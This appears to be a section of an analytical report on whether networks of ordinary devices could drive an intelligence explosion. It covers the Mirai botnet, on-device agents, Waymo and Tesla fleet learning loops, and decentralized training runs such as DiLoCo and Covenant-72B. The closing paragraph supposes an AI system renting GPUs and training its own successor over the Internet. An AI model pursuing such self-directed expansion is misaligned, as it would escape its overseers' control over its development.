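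This effect was the sum of the traffic from many cameras and video recorders. It was an emergent ability in the loose sense, since no single device could have produced it. The hosting company OVH reported an attack that reached one terabit per second from 145,000 devices, or about 7 megabits per second from each. Every device did the same simple thing at the same time and needed no results from the others, so delays between them hardly mattered. Doubling the number of devices would roughly double the traffic, but it would not make any of them better at choosing targets, which the devices didn't do anyway.

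Competing operators each controlled part of the peak of 600,000 infected devices, running their own versions of Mirai after somebody released its source code in September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. The versions gained features and became harder to detect over time because people changed them, and the devices ran whatever their operators sent.

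The years since then offer a rough test of whether more devices make a difference. The Internet of Things has grown for almost a decade, and Mirai's descendants are still flooding targets. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites a Cloudflare report that ranked Mirai-based traffic third among types of network-level denial-of-service attack in the first quarter of 2025.

### Devices that can hold a language model

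So far the devices have been microcontrollers, or machines doing work that a microcontroller could handle. Defenders of intelligent networks can fairly point out that the hardware is changing. IoT Analytics expects the share of devices with AI accelerators to rise sharply in the coming years, and chipmakers have begun to build these accelerators into microcontrollers. Even a share just under 1% would be about 200 million devices. Phones and personal computers, which these counts usually exclude, are far more powerful.

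A good personal computer can now run a language model with seven or eight billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 7 or 8 GB, or about half that with stronger compression, which is small enough for expensive phones. One machine can hold a model that would otherwise have to be spread across about 30,000 microcontrollers, and data can pass between its layers without Internet delays.

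*Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper, expects AI agents to move onto personal devices. In recent agents, the software around the model keeps the agent's memory, manages its tools and builds up its skills. If the model is a replaceable part, switching from a large one in a data centre to a small one at home is fairly easy. The paper argues that this arrangement suits most everyday personal work, but doesn't claim that a small model matches a large one. A home hub running such an agent could read the thermostat, cameras and door sensors and operate the appliances. The household would then contain a moderately general AI, though the thermostat itself would be no more capable than before.

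Devices like these could also cooperate directly. *PPAI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each user keeps one specialised agent and can pass questions to other users' agents. The paper compares five agents, each built on a different model with seven or eight billion weights, on exam questions covering many subjects. None was best at everything; one was clearly better at medicine and two others at mathematics.

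The prototype uses these differences. It places each incoming question on a kind of map of subjects, compares the position with each agent's record in those subjects, and shortlists agents. It then estimates how busy the shortlisted agents are, because the best one would otherwise collect a long queue. On many subjects the second-best agent was less than 5% worse, so sending it the question instead makes little difference. Wang and colleagues report that the system raised accuracy by up to 7.96%, averaged over several tasks, and cut waiting time by 16.34% compared with a baseline.

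Sending each question to the right specialist probably counts as collective intelligence, but only barely. A group that does this can beat every one of its members across a whole exam. But the agents don't work on questions together, so the group answers each question only as well as the agent that receives it, and it can't answer one that is too hard for all of them.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a network in which agents work more like a team. They point out that personal computers became far more valuable once people connected them, and they expect the same of agents. In their design, an agent that needs help broadcasts a short summary of the task, and agents that judge they could contribute contact it. The partners check each other's identities and reputations, agree on who does what, and start work. This would let agents divide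 up a job that nobody had planned for, such as analysing a dataset, writing a report on it and drawing the figures.

Most of this is still theoretical. The evidence consists of simulations of how agents find partners and how a reputation system copes with cheating, plus a prototype used to measure the overhead of checking identities. Zhang and colleagues state that they are not reporting a complete working system, and they have no results on whether a group of agents does better work than its best member.

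### What this changes about the four conditions

Computing power and communication change the most. When a whole model fits on one machine, the agents need to exchange only requests and finished work. A delay of 50 milliseconds is trivial for a message that took ten seconds to write. The calculation about four million microcontrollers is a serious objection to spreading one mind over many tiny chips, but it barely applies to a network in which each machine runs a whole model.

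The ability to do AI research also improves, from none to a little. Small language models can write programs, and one of the five models that Wang and colleagues compared specialised in reasoning about code. But this ability comes from models trained in a data centre, not from connecting the devices. Models that fit on a laptop are also much weaker than the largest ones.

The Internet of Things does offer AI research a distinctive source of data. Billions of sensors record movement, sound, temperature and the working of machines, much of which nobody has ever described in text. Benthall argued that large gains in intelligence have to come partly from outside the program, and sensor data is a plausible outside source. A company that pooled these records might train an AI system with a much better model of the physical world, though it would do so on its own large computers rather than on the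 devices. The records also seldom come with labels, a weakness that Pavan and colleagues stress. A motion sensor, for example, records how someone's arm moved but not whether the person was waving or falling.

An agent on a personal computer has more ways to improve itself than a thermostat does. It can add to its memory and write itself new tools, and its owner can fine-tune its weights on a particular subject. These changes can make the agent considerably more useful. Producing a more capable underlying model is a much bigger job, and whether ordinary machines could do it together depends on how well training can be divided among them.

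The ability to test for improvement changes least. Agents on a personal computer can at least test code, but Pavan and colleagues note that engineers can't fully check a learning system on sensor devices before it starts work, because the model it will end up with doesn't exist yet. Agent networks also keep scores, but these measure whether an existing agent is good at medicine or keeps its promises, not whether a new agent design would be better. Zhang and colleagues propose a loop that resembles self-improvement, in which language models would study attacks on the network and rewrite its rules for cooperation. The loop would improve only the rules, not the agents, and they leave testing it to later work.

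## Fleets of self-driving cars

Each car in a self-driving fleet carries a powerful computer, and one company gathers data from the whole fleet and tests each new version of the software before the cars receive it. A network of household appliances lacks these features. If an ordinary network could improve itself, a car fleet would be one of the more likely places for that to happen.

Most of the evidence comes from two American companies. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis, called robotaxis. By May 2026 it operated in eleven cities and had given 20 million rides, half of them in the previous seven months, according to Training Data's podcast interview *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026). Tesla sells its cars to the public, and its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system drives while the owner watches the road. Su (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* that Tesla had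 delivered more than 10 million cars by October 2026 and had 1.74 million active subscriptions to this system. Tesla also runs a smaller robotaxi service.

### How a fleet learns

Waymo has described its method in two documents, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The steps are roughly these:

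1. The cars carry passengers and record what happens. This changes nothing in the driving model.
2. An AI model called the Critic goes through the recordings and flags poor driving, such as uncomfortable braking or a breach of traffic law. Waymo's engineers decided what it should look for, and they study the most complex cases themselves.
3. Waymo generates examples of what the car should have done and retrains the model on them. The weights change at this step.
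4. The large models that result are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do.
5. The new version drives in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the faults have gone.
6. People at Waymo weigh the test results and decide whether the new version is safe enough. If they approve it, the cars receive it.

The driving model in a car therefore does not learn from its own mistakes. If it handles a junction badly on Monday, it will probably do the same on Tuesday, unless Waymo has released a new version in between.

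Tesla's executives described parts of a similar loop in The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Owners had by then driven 6 billion miles with the supervised system. Tesla trains its models centrally, and its cluster in Texas is equivalent to about 67,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI, according to *Tesla registra il marchio Megapod per vendere data center AI* (2026). The models also practise in a simulator that generates realistic video. Owners then download the new version, starting with those who have asked for early releases. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, advised most people to skip the first release of version 14, which he expected to be safe but jerky. He also said that Tesla would soon give the model about ten times as many weights and add some explicit reasoning, which are both design changes chosen by Tesla's staff.

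The loop is still more automatic than it sounds. Waymo's driving system, simulator and Critic all derive from one large model, so an improvement to that model can improve the driving system as well as the simulations and evaluations used to train the next version. This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense. But the system gets better only at driving and evaluating driving, while people choose the learning algorithm, the model's structure and what counts as good driving. For example, early developers of self-driving cars built separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, whereas Waymo's engineers moved to a few large models. The Critic could not have produced that change, because it only evaluates driving.

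Sharing one model also has a drawback, because a Critic derived from the same model as the driving system may have some of the same blind spots. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving system would be "grading its own homework". The risk of shared blind spots is one reason to keep people in the last step.

Simulation weakens the objection in *The Singularity Called* that events on the road don't speed up with the car's computer, because simulated events run faster on faster computers. Introducing its newest simulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that its software drives billions of virtual miles and practises complex situations long before a real car encounters them. The software learns there by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties for the results, and more computers allow more practice per day.

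However, the simulator is a model of recorded traffic, and Waymo insists that no amount of simulation can replace miles driven entirely by the software. Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since it has a long head start in such miles. The claim is still plausible, because a simulator may leave out whatever its makers have never recorded.

### What more data and computing power achieve

The most detailed evidence on how driving models improve comes from Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. These Waymo researchers took 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers and trained 84 models of different sizes, from 900,000 to 118 million weights. Each model received five seconds of traffic and had to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. The prediction error of the best models fell along a curve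 of this form:

error = a × C^b + floor

C is the training compute in FLOP, and the researchers fitted the other three numbers to their results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error above the floor. According to the fit, the best use of ten times as much compute is to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

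The floor might come from events in traffic that nobody could predict, such as a cyclist suddenly changing their mind. Baniodeh and colleagues do not rule out that it comes instead from their limited dataset or from the simplified descriptions of traffic given to the models.

They then put the models in control of simulated cars for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or ended up far ahead of or far behind the human driver's position along the route. As training compute grew, the number of failures fell along a similar curve.

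The researchers set aside separate scenes for these tests, so the result is good evidence of generalisation within driving, but it gives no sign of an intelligence explosion. The gains came from compute that Waymo supplied and experiments that its researchers designed, and each further gain of the same proportion requires ten times as much compute as the last. The driving test also can't reveal much about driving better than people do, because a model that copied the human driver exactly would get perfect marks, provided the human hadn't crashed.

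The choice of data matters as well as the amount. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), *ONE-Drive* (Zheng et al., 2024) showed that adding rare situations to the training data works better than adding random ones. A fleet ten times as large will meet more rare events, but people, or a program they have set up, must pick them out from many uneventful miles.

### New cities and the safety record

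Waymo uses detailed maps to speed up its testing in each place it serves. The car uses the map alongside data from its cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It must still handle changes, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Its radar works through heavy rain and fog, and the simulator can change the weather in a recorded scene.

Tesla enters new cities cautiously. On the 2025 call, Musk spoke of keeping a safety driver in the car for perhaps three months, in case the city had a very difficult junction that would cause one trip in 10,000 to fail. In Miami, Tesla started in July 2026 with about 25 square miles, leaving out downtown and Miami Beach. It had expanded the area to about 59 square miles by mid-November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla changes vehicle computers from 'AI' to 'SI,' reflecting President Trump change* (2026).

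Miami was Tesla's first robotaxi market outside Texas and California. Musk had expected Tesla to be operating robotaxis in Nevada, Florida and Arizona by the end of 2025. The delay could be due to regulation as well as the technology, since PYMNTS's *Tesla Bets Future Growth on Optimus Robots and Autonomous Vehicles* notes that Tesla needs approval city by city and state by state.

A system that drives well in one city can learn to drive in another with some extra work and checking. This generalisation is useful but limited, because both cities have the same kinds of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights.

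Waymo's safety figures are impressive, but it is too early to judge Tesla's. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that Waymo's cars drove more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Compared with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities, they had 92% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and more than 80% fewer that injured anyone or set off an airbag. These are the company's own figures, and the total distance has since passed 200 million miles. Su reports that Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September 2026. That is about one hundredth of Waymo's distance, too little to show much about serious crashes, which are rare.

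Waymo's cars make mistakes. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links the company's decision to publish more about its methods to several incidents in which pets died. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still "hallucinate", or produce confident errors. Such errors are harder to correct in a car than in a chatbot, whose user can ask again.

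There is much less evidence of transfer beyond driving. On the 2025 call Ashok Elluswamy, who directs Tesla's driving software, expected the same technology to work in Tesla's trucks after "a little bit of data" from them. Musk claimed that most of the cars' "real-world intelligence" transfers to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. The robot would be the better test, since a truck is still a vehicle, but cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports plans for an "Optimus academy" to teach the robots their tasks, with the first deliveries to customers perhaps a year away. Some transfer is likely, because cars and robots both have to recognise objects and move among them. None of this is evidence of transfer to programming or research, where an intelligence explosion would have to start.

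### Does driving require general intelligence?

One argument is that a fleet might become generally intelligent anyway. A driver has to guess whether a child on the pavement will run into the road, what another driver's hesitation means, and whether to follow a police officer whose hand signals contradict the traffic light. Waymo says that driving requires "complex, chain-of-thought reasoning". If the hardest situations require common sense, a company that keeps training its model until its cars can handle everything may give the model common sense without intending to.

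This argument is stronger for cars than for the Internet's routers, because cars that drive among people face some of the varied demands under which evolution produced general ability.

But Waymo's engineers have dealt with the hard situations by using knowledge that did not come from its fleet. One part of Waymo's large model combines the sensor data for quick reactions. Another part is a vision-language model, which works with both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then adapted it to driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that checked only for free space would drive past. The vision-language model can use Gemini's knowledge of the world to recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

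The vision-language model supplies hints while faster parts of the system steer and brake. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space.

A fleet's own data may also leave out much of what a general mind would need. In the experiment by Baniodeh and colleagues, the model's input represented a pedestrian as a moving box with a position, a direction and a speed. The model could never learn what a hand signal means from more data of that kind. Video contains far more information, but a model trained only to steer is unlikely to retain anything that doesn't affect steering.

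The small size of driving models also suggests that driving doesn't require a general intellect. Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best driving model for a given amount of training compute was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, although they think this partly reflects how much data it takes to cover rare situations. Tesla's current driving model has about 3 billion weights, according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026), fewer than half as many as the language models that run on a good personal computer. Musk said in November 2026 that the computer already in Tesla's new cars is enough for "superhuman driving". If he is right, even superhuman driving doesn't require a general intellect, but his forecasts about self-driving have often been too optimistic.

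The rare situations that self-driving cars still can't handle may require more general ability than today's cars have. But a company that wants to give a car common sense can get it far more easily from a general model than by developing it from driving data. A car that could handle every situation would then be a sign of progress in general AI made elsewhere. It still might not be able to do AI research, which most people with plenty of common sense can't do.

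In November 2026, Tesla renamed the "AI computer" in its cars the "SI computer", for "super intelligence", after President Trump announced that the US government would use that term for artificial intelligence. Teslarati reported that the change affected neither the computing resources nor the model, so the new dashboard label is not evidence of superintelligence either.

### Disruptive without superintelligence

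Self-driving technology could change a great deal while remaining narrow. *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (TRANSCEND Media Service, 2015) is a hostile review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It calls superintelligence technically implausible but argues that AI needs "little or no technical progress beyond that demonstrated by self-driving cars" to have devastating economic, strategic and political effects. The TRANSCEND version is a repost, probably of an essay that Edward Moore Geist wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in the same month.

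Its example is a set of submarine-hunting drones that the US military's research agency was developing. Countries with nuclear weapons keep some of those weapons on submarines because submarines are hard to find. A drone that could follow a submarine for weeks would undermine that advantage, even if it could do nothing else.

The review's case against superintelligence has held up less well. It says that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much intelligence, which no longer describes the field. It also relies on a lesson from the 1970s, that an AI program's power comes from its knowledge and hardly at all from its method of reasoning. Even if that lesson holds, it doesn't support the idea of an intelligent fleet, because the knowledge the cars collect is about traffic. The warning about disruption doesn't depend on any of this, since a robotaxi can take a taxi driver's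 job without being able to do any other.

### Parked cars as a computer

On the October 2025 call, Musk wondered whether cars with much faster chips might have more intelligence than they needed and become bored. He suggested using the idle ones as "a giant distributed inference fleet", and supposed that Tesla might one day have 100 million cars with a kilowatt of computing hardware in each:

100,000,000 cars × 1 kilowatt = 100 gigawatts

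The multiplication is correct, but both inputs are guesses about the distant future. Tesla has delivered about 10 million cars so far. At 3 million a year, a rate that Musk hoped to reach within two years, it would take 30 years to deliver another 90 million and reach 100 million, or longer if scrapped cars are subtracted. If every Tesla delivered so far were still in use and had a kilowatt to spare, the total would be 10 gigawatts. That total measures electric power, not how much computing the cars would do.

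The kilowatt figure also looks doubtful. Musk made the suggestion while discussing AI5, a new chip he called 40 times better than the existing AI4 by some measures, but in November 2026 he said that AI5 would go to Optimus and that cars would stay with AI4. Owners may also object because they would bear the extra electricity use and hardware wear, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says idling Tesla cars could create massive 100-million-vehicle strong computer* points out. Running at a kilowatt for ten hours overnight would use 10 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 60 kilometres.

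A reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article cites a 2023 teardown that found 16 GB of working memory on the AI4 board. With that much memory per car, and the owners' agreement, the trillion-weight model that would need nearly four million microcontrollers would fit on about 63 cars. It would run hardly any faster than on the microcontrollers, because with about one layer per car, each word would still need 60 transfers across the network and take about 3 seconds.

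The sensible alternative is for each car to run a small model by itself. The fleet could then handle millions of separate requests at once, much as volunteers' home computers worked on separate pieces of a scientific problem in SETI@home and Folding@home. This would provide a large supply of modest AI, but adding more cars would not improve any single answer.

Musk made the idea more specific in March 2026, when he announced that "Digital Optimus", a joint project of Tesla and his AI company xAI, works in all cars with AI4, so that "your car can do office work for you when not driving", as Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars* reported. He also spoke of millions of dedicated units at Tesla's charging stations. Earlier that year, *Elon Musk a distribuovaná AI*, a post on the Czech blog Radkův poznámkový blok, noted that Tesla offered neither a product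 nor a pilot project for computing on parked cars. No public launch seems to have followed Musk's announcement by late November.

According to Basenor's *Tesla's Digital Optimus* (2026), a post by a seller of Tesla accessories, Grok, xAI's general model, does the high-level reasoning in the design, while an agent built by Tesla carries out the quick actions, based on the last five seconds of activity on a screen. Musk had said on the 2025 call that nobody could fit Grok in a car, so the reasoning would presumably happen in a data centre.

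Spare computing power could still matter if somebody had a small model that was good at AI research. Ten million parked cars could run a great many copies of it, which might speed up the research. But people would have trained that model elsewhere, and it would be just as capable on any other computers with enough memory. Running it would not make it more intelligent, because inference does not change the weights. Training a new model on the cars would require much more communication between them, and Musk did not propose it. Tesla trains its own models in data centres, and in 2026 it applied to trademark the name Megapod for modular data-centre hardware.

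## Training one AI model across ordinary machines on the Internet

A million machines can each run a copy of a model without much contact with one another. Training is harder, because it has to produce a single set of weights that reflects what every machine has processed. If this problem were solved, could scattered machines such as parked cars or home computers supply enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time?

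The microcontrollers in most connected devices have far too little memory to help with training. Computers with graphics processors (GPUs) are better candidates. Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, but the chips also suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

### Why the machines must exchange updates

The standard way to share the work is data-parallel training. Every machine starts with an identical copy of the model, and each step goes like this:

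1. Each machine takes a different batch of text and runs its copy on it, predicting every token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it.
2. From the errors, the machine calculates a gradient, a list showing how each weight should change to reduce them.
3. The machines send one another their gradients and average them.
4. Every machine adjusts its weights using the same average, so the copies stay identical.

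If a thousand machines skipped the exchange, their copies of the model would diverge into a thousand different models, each trained on a thousandth of the text.

Chips in a data centre make these exchanges several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the connections inside a server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and those between servers at tens. A home connection is thousands of times slower. For a model with ten billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one exchange at 100 megabits per second takes nearly 27 minutes:

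10,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 20 GB

20 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 megabits per second = 1,600 seconds

A training run needs tens of thousands of steps. At 60,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take three years, and larger models would take longer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that ordinary data-parallel training of a model with 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

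The obvious remedy is to exchange less often. If the machines do so once every 500 steps, the cost per step is small:

1,600 seconds ÷ 500 steps = 3.2 seconds per step

Each exchange is as large as before, but the time it takes is spread over many training steps, as *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) explains. This cuts the three years to a little over two days. But the copies now drift apart between exchanges, and it isn't obvious that combining them will give a good model.

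### The DiLoCo algorithm

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found a way to combine the copies that works well, at least for small models. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, called it Distributed Low-Communication training. It uses two optimisers, which are rules for turning a gradient into changes to the weights. One round has four steps:

1. Every participant copies the shared weights.
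2. Each participant trains alone for 500 steps on its own data, using a common optimiser called AdamW. This is the inner optimiser.
3. Each participant subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The difference sums up 500 steps of learning.
4. The participants average these differences. The outer optimiser treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights.

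For k participants, the last two steps are:

average difference = (1/k) × the sum of (shared weights − participant's new weights)

new shared weights = outer optimiser (shared weights, average difference)

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts the average difference, which makes the new shared weights the plain average of everyone's weights. Douillard and colleagues found that this kind of rule performed poorly and that Nesterov momentum worked best. Nesterov momentum carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so changes in a consistent direction build up.

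A participant can be a single computer or a group of chips with fast connections to one another, as long as the group can hold the whole model.

The main experiment used eight participants and a partly trained model with 150 million weights. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training, which used the same amount of computation and 500 times as much communication. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

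Increasing the number of participants from 8 to 64 used eight times as much computation but reduced perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model in the experiments had just 400 million weights. The comparison with ordinary training may also favour DiLoCo, because the researchers tuned the outer optimiser and left the other training settings unchanged.

Epoch AI calculates from the data in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that training a model with eight participants instead of one harms it about as much as dividing its training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in participants had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce an equally good model. This is a long extrapolation from small numbers of participants, and Epoch AI calls it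 naive.

### Who has trained a model this way

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion weights. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a run in which 30 providers supplied computers, with up to 14 participants on three continents at a time. Each participant trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and the exchange then took seven or eight minutes. To shorten the exchange, participants rounded each number to one byte before sending it.

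None of this happened on home machines. Each participant was a group of eight H100s, so the run used at most 112 data-centre chips. Members of the public could join only by renting H100s through Prime Intellect's platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*

INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model. It scored 32.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which guessing gets 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with about 40% more compute, scored 41.7%. But Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's overall ability was similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used about the same amount of training compute, so the scattered hardware may not have been the main cause of INTELLECT-1's low score.

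Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-2, with reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) argues that this kind of training suits scattered machines. A machine can work by itself on one problem for a long time, then send back only the text of its attempt. A program scores the attempts, and a smaller set of training machines uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. The machines making the attempts can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update.

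More than 800 machines or groups of machines attempted problems to help train INTELLECT-2. Together they did about four times as much computation as the machines that adjusted the model's weights. This method needs problems whose answers a program can check and a model that can already solve some of them. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights.

The biggest well-documented training run of 2026 is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Anybody with suitable hardware could take part without approval. At least 70 participants did so over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 contributing at a time. Software tested whether each submitted update reduced the model's errors and used the best ones. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

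"Suitable hardware" meant at least eight B200s, data-centre chips even faster than the H100, so an ordinary home computer would not have qualified. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, over connections no faster than a good home line. The exchange was short because participants sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, coarsely rounded, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This reduced the data sent by a factor of 146.

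Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, at 80.6% against 84.3%. Training over the Internet can therefore produce a model roughly as good as one of the same size trained in a data centre, although this comparison is with a model released in 2023. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. In March 2026 it began training a new version and promised to publish the weights, which would let others test it.

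### The run that used gaming hardware

Pluralis-8B, a model that the company Pluralis Research trained between 14 May and 23 June 2026, is a much better test of ordinary machines. A gaming card usually can't hold everything needed to train a model this large, so the company divided the model's 32 blocks of layers into seven stages and gave each machine one stage.

Data therefore has to travel from stage to stage, which also made a model spread over microcontrollers so slow. Each piece of text would normally require sending about 671 megabits from each stage to the next. Avraham and colleagues redesigned the model so that each stage sends a hundredth as many numbers, from which the next stage can reconstruct the rest exactly. The pipeline also handles many pieces of text at once, so machines can keep working despite delays between stages. Machines holding the same stage trained separately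 and averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, without pausing training.

Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, with about 60 connected at a time. Around 180 had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), about 75 had workstation cards, and a similar number had the L40S, a data-centre chip.

The median machine in the run had 504 GB of working memory, far more than home computers have, so many of the gaming cards were probably in servers rather than home computers. Pluralis also provided 44 machines of its own and ran the first and last stages only on them. Those two stages accounted for 30% of the run's theoretical computing speed.

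The machines processed about 63% as much text as data-centre H100s with the same theoretical speed would have. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training recovered even after many left at once. The model's errors fell almost as fast as in a shorter comparison run on a dedicated cluster. Both models had the same redesign, so the comparison shows only that using unreliable machines did little harm, not how much the redesign itself reduced quality.

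### How far this is from the frontier

Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly 6 × weights × tokens. For each token, running the model takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about four more. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In its analysis of Grok 4's training resources, Epoch AI says this figure is very uncertain because it depends on vague public statements by xAI, so the comparison in the table below is approximate.

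| Run | Weights | Tokens | Most hardware at once | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute was larger by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | about 100 mixed GPUs | 3.1 × 10^22 | 16,000 times |

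To see what closing the gap would take, imagine a million home GPUs, each capable of 10^14 FLOP per second and doing useful work at 20% of that speed:

1,000,000 × 10^14 × 0.2 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

The 20% figure is not pessimistic, since Pluralis-8B averaged about 24% at its best and excluded machines with slow connections. But the 290-day figure leaves out any further communication delays at this scale, memory limits, and owners switching off their computers.

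One gaming card can't hold a frontier model. A model with a trillion weights would occupy 2,000 GB at two bytes per weight, and training requires several times more for gradients and the optimiser's records. If each copy needed 500 cards, a million cards would hold 2,000 copies. Training these copies separately would require about 4.4 times as much computation, by the same naive rule that gave a factor of six for 10,000 participants. This would increase the training time from 290 days to three and a half years. These rough figures suggest that the project would be slow but not physically impossible.

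Frontier models would continue to advance during those three and a half years. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms might let the volunteers match an older model with less computation, but companies with data centres would benefit from those algorithms too.

### Could anyone gather the machines?

Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth won't limit this kind of training soon, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways to reduce communication. Larger models also need less communication relative to their computation. When engineers divide a model by layers and make each layer wider, the computation grows with the square of the width, but the data passing between layers grows only in proportion to the width.

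Epoch AI is more doubtful that anyone can gather enough hardware. The computation used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B fell well short of that pace, using less than twice the computation of Consilience 40B, a run that the company Nous Research began in 2025.

Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comparable to GPT-4's but far below Grok 4's. The imaginary network of a million GPUs would need to run at eight times Folding@home's peak speed for months.

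Bitcoin is the more optimistic comparison. Its miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Miners buy this equipment because they expect to earn money from it, so a training network would need to offer a similar return. Covenant-72B's rewards are an early attempt to do so. Taking both comparisons into account, Epoch AI expects that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but thinks they are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

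Companies at the frontier have little reason to use strangers' computers, since they can afford more efficient data centres, but they may use related methods to connect their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the Internet, which uses very different hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run across about a dozen sites with a total power of 10 gigawatts. Such a run would train a frontier model on a network of computers thousands of kilometres apart, but none of them would be ordinary machines.

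### What people supply and what the network supplies

In all of these runs, the network provided computing power and carried data, while people supplied the learning algorithm, the training data and the objective, which was usually to predict the next token. Pluralis Research chose a collection of educational web pages as its training data, and its software assigned each new machine to whichever stage needed another machine. Adding machines might have shortened the training, but the model would still have learned to predict the same pages.

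People also intervened during training. In the Covenant-72B run, fewer participants took part than the original schedule assumed, so the team held the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) steady for 13,500 steps. Near the end, when progress slowed, it reduced the outer optimiser's learning rate. The machines could not have made either decision, because their software only carried out the training and checked that updates were useful.

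The finished model doesn't depend on the network that trained it. Douillard and colleagues note that a DiLoCo model is the same size and runs at the same speed as one trained in the ordinary way. Pluralis designed its system so that no participant holds all the weights, but that is a choice about ownership and doesn't affect what the model can do.

The organiser could itself be an AI system. If it were good enough at AI research, it could write the training software, choose the data, rent GPUs from their owners and train its successor over the Internet. The network would supply the computing power for an intelligence explosion, but the research ability would have to come from the AI system.

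## How far systems trained for one task generalise

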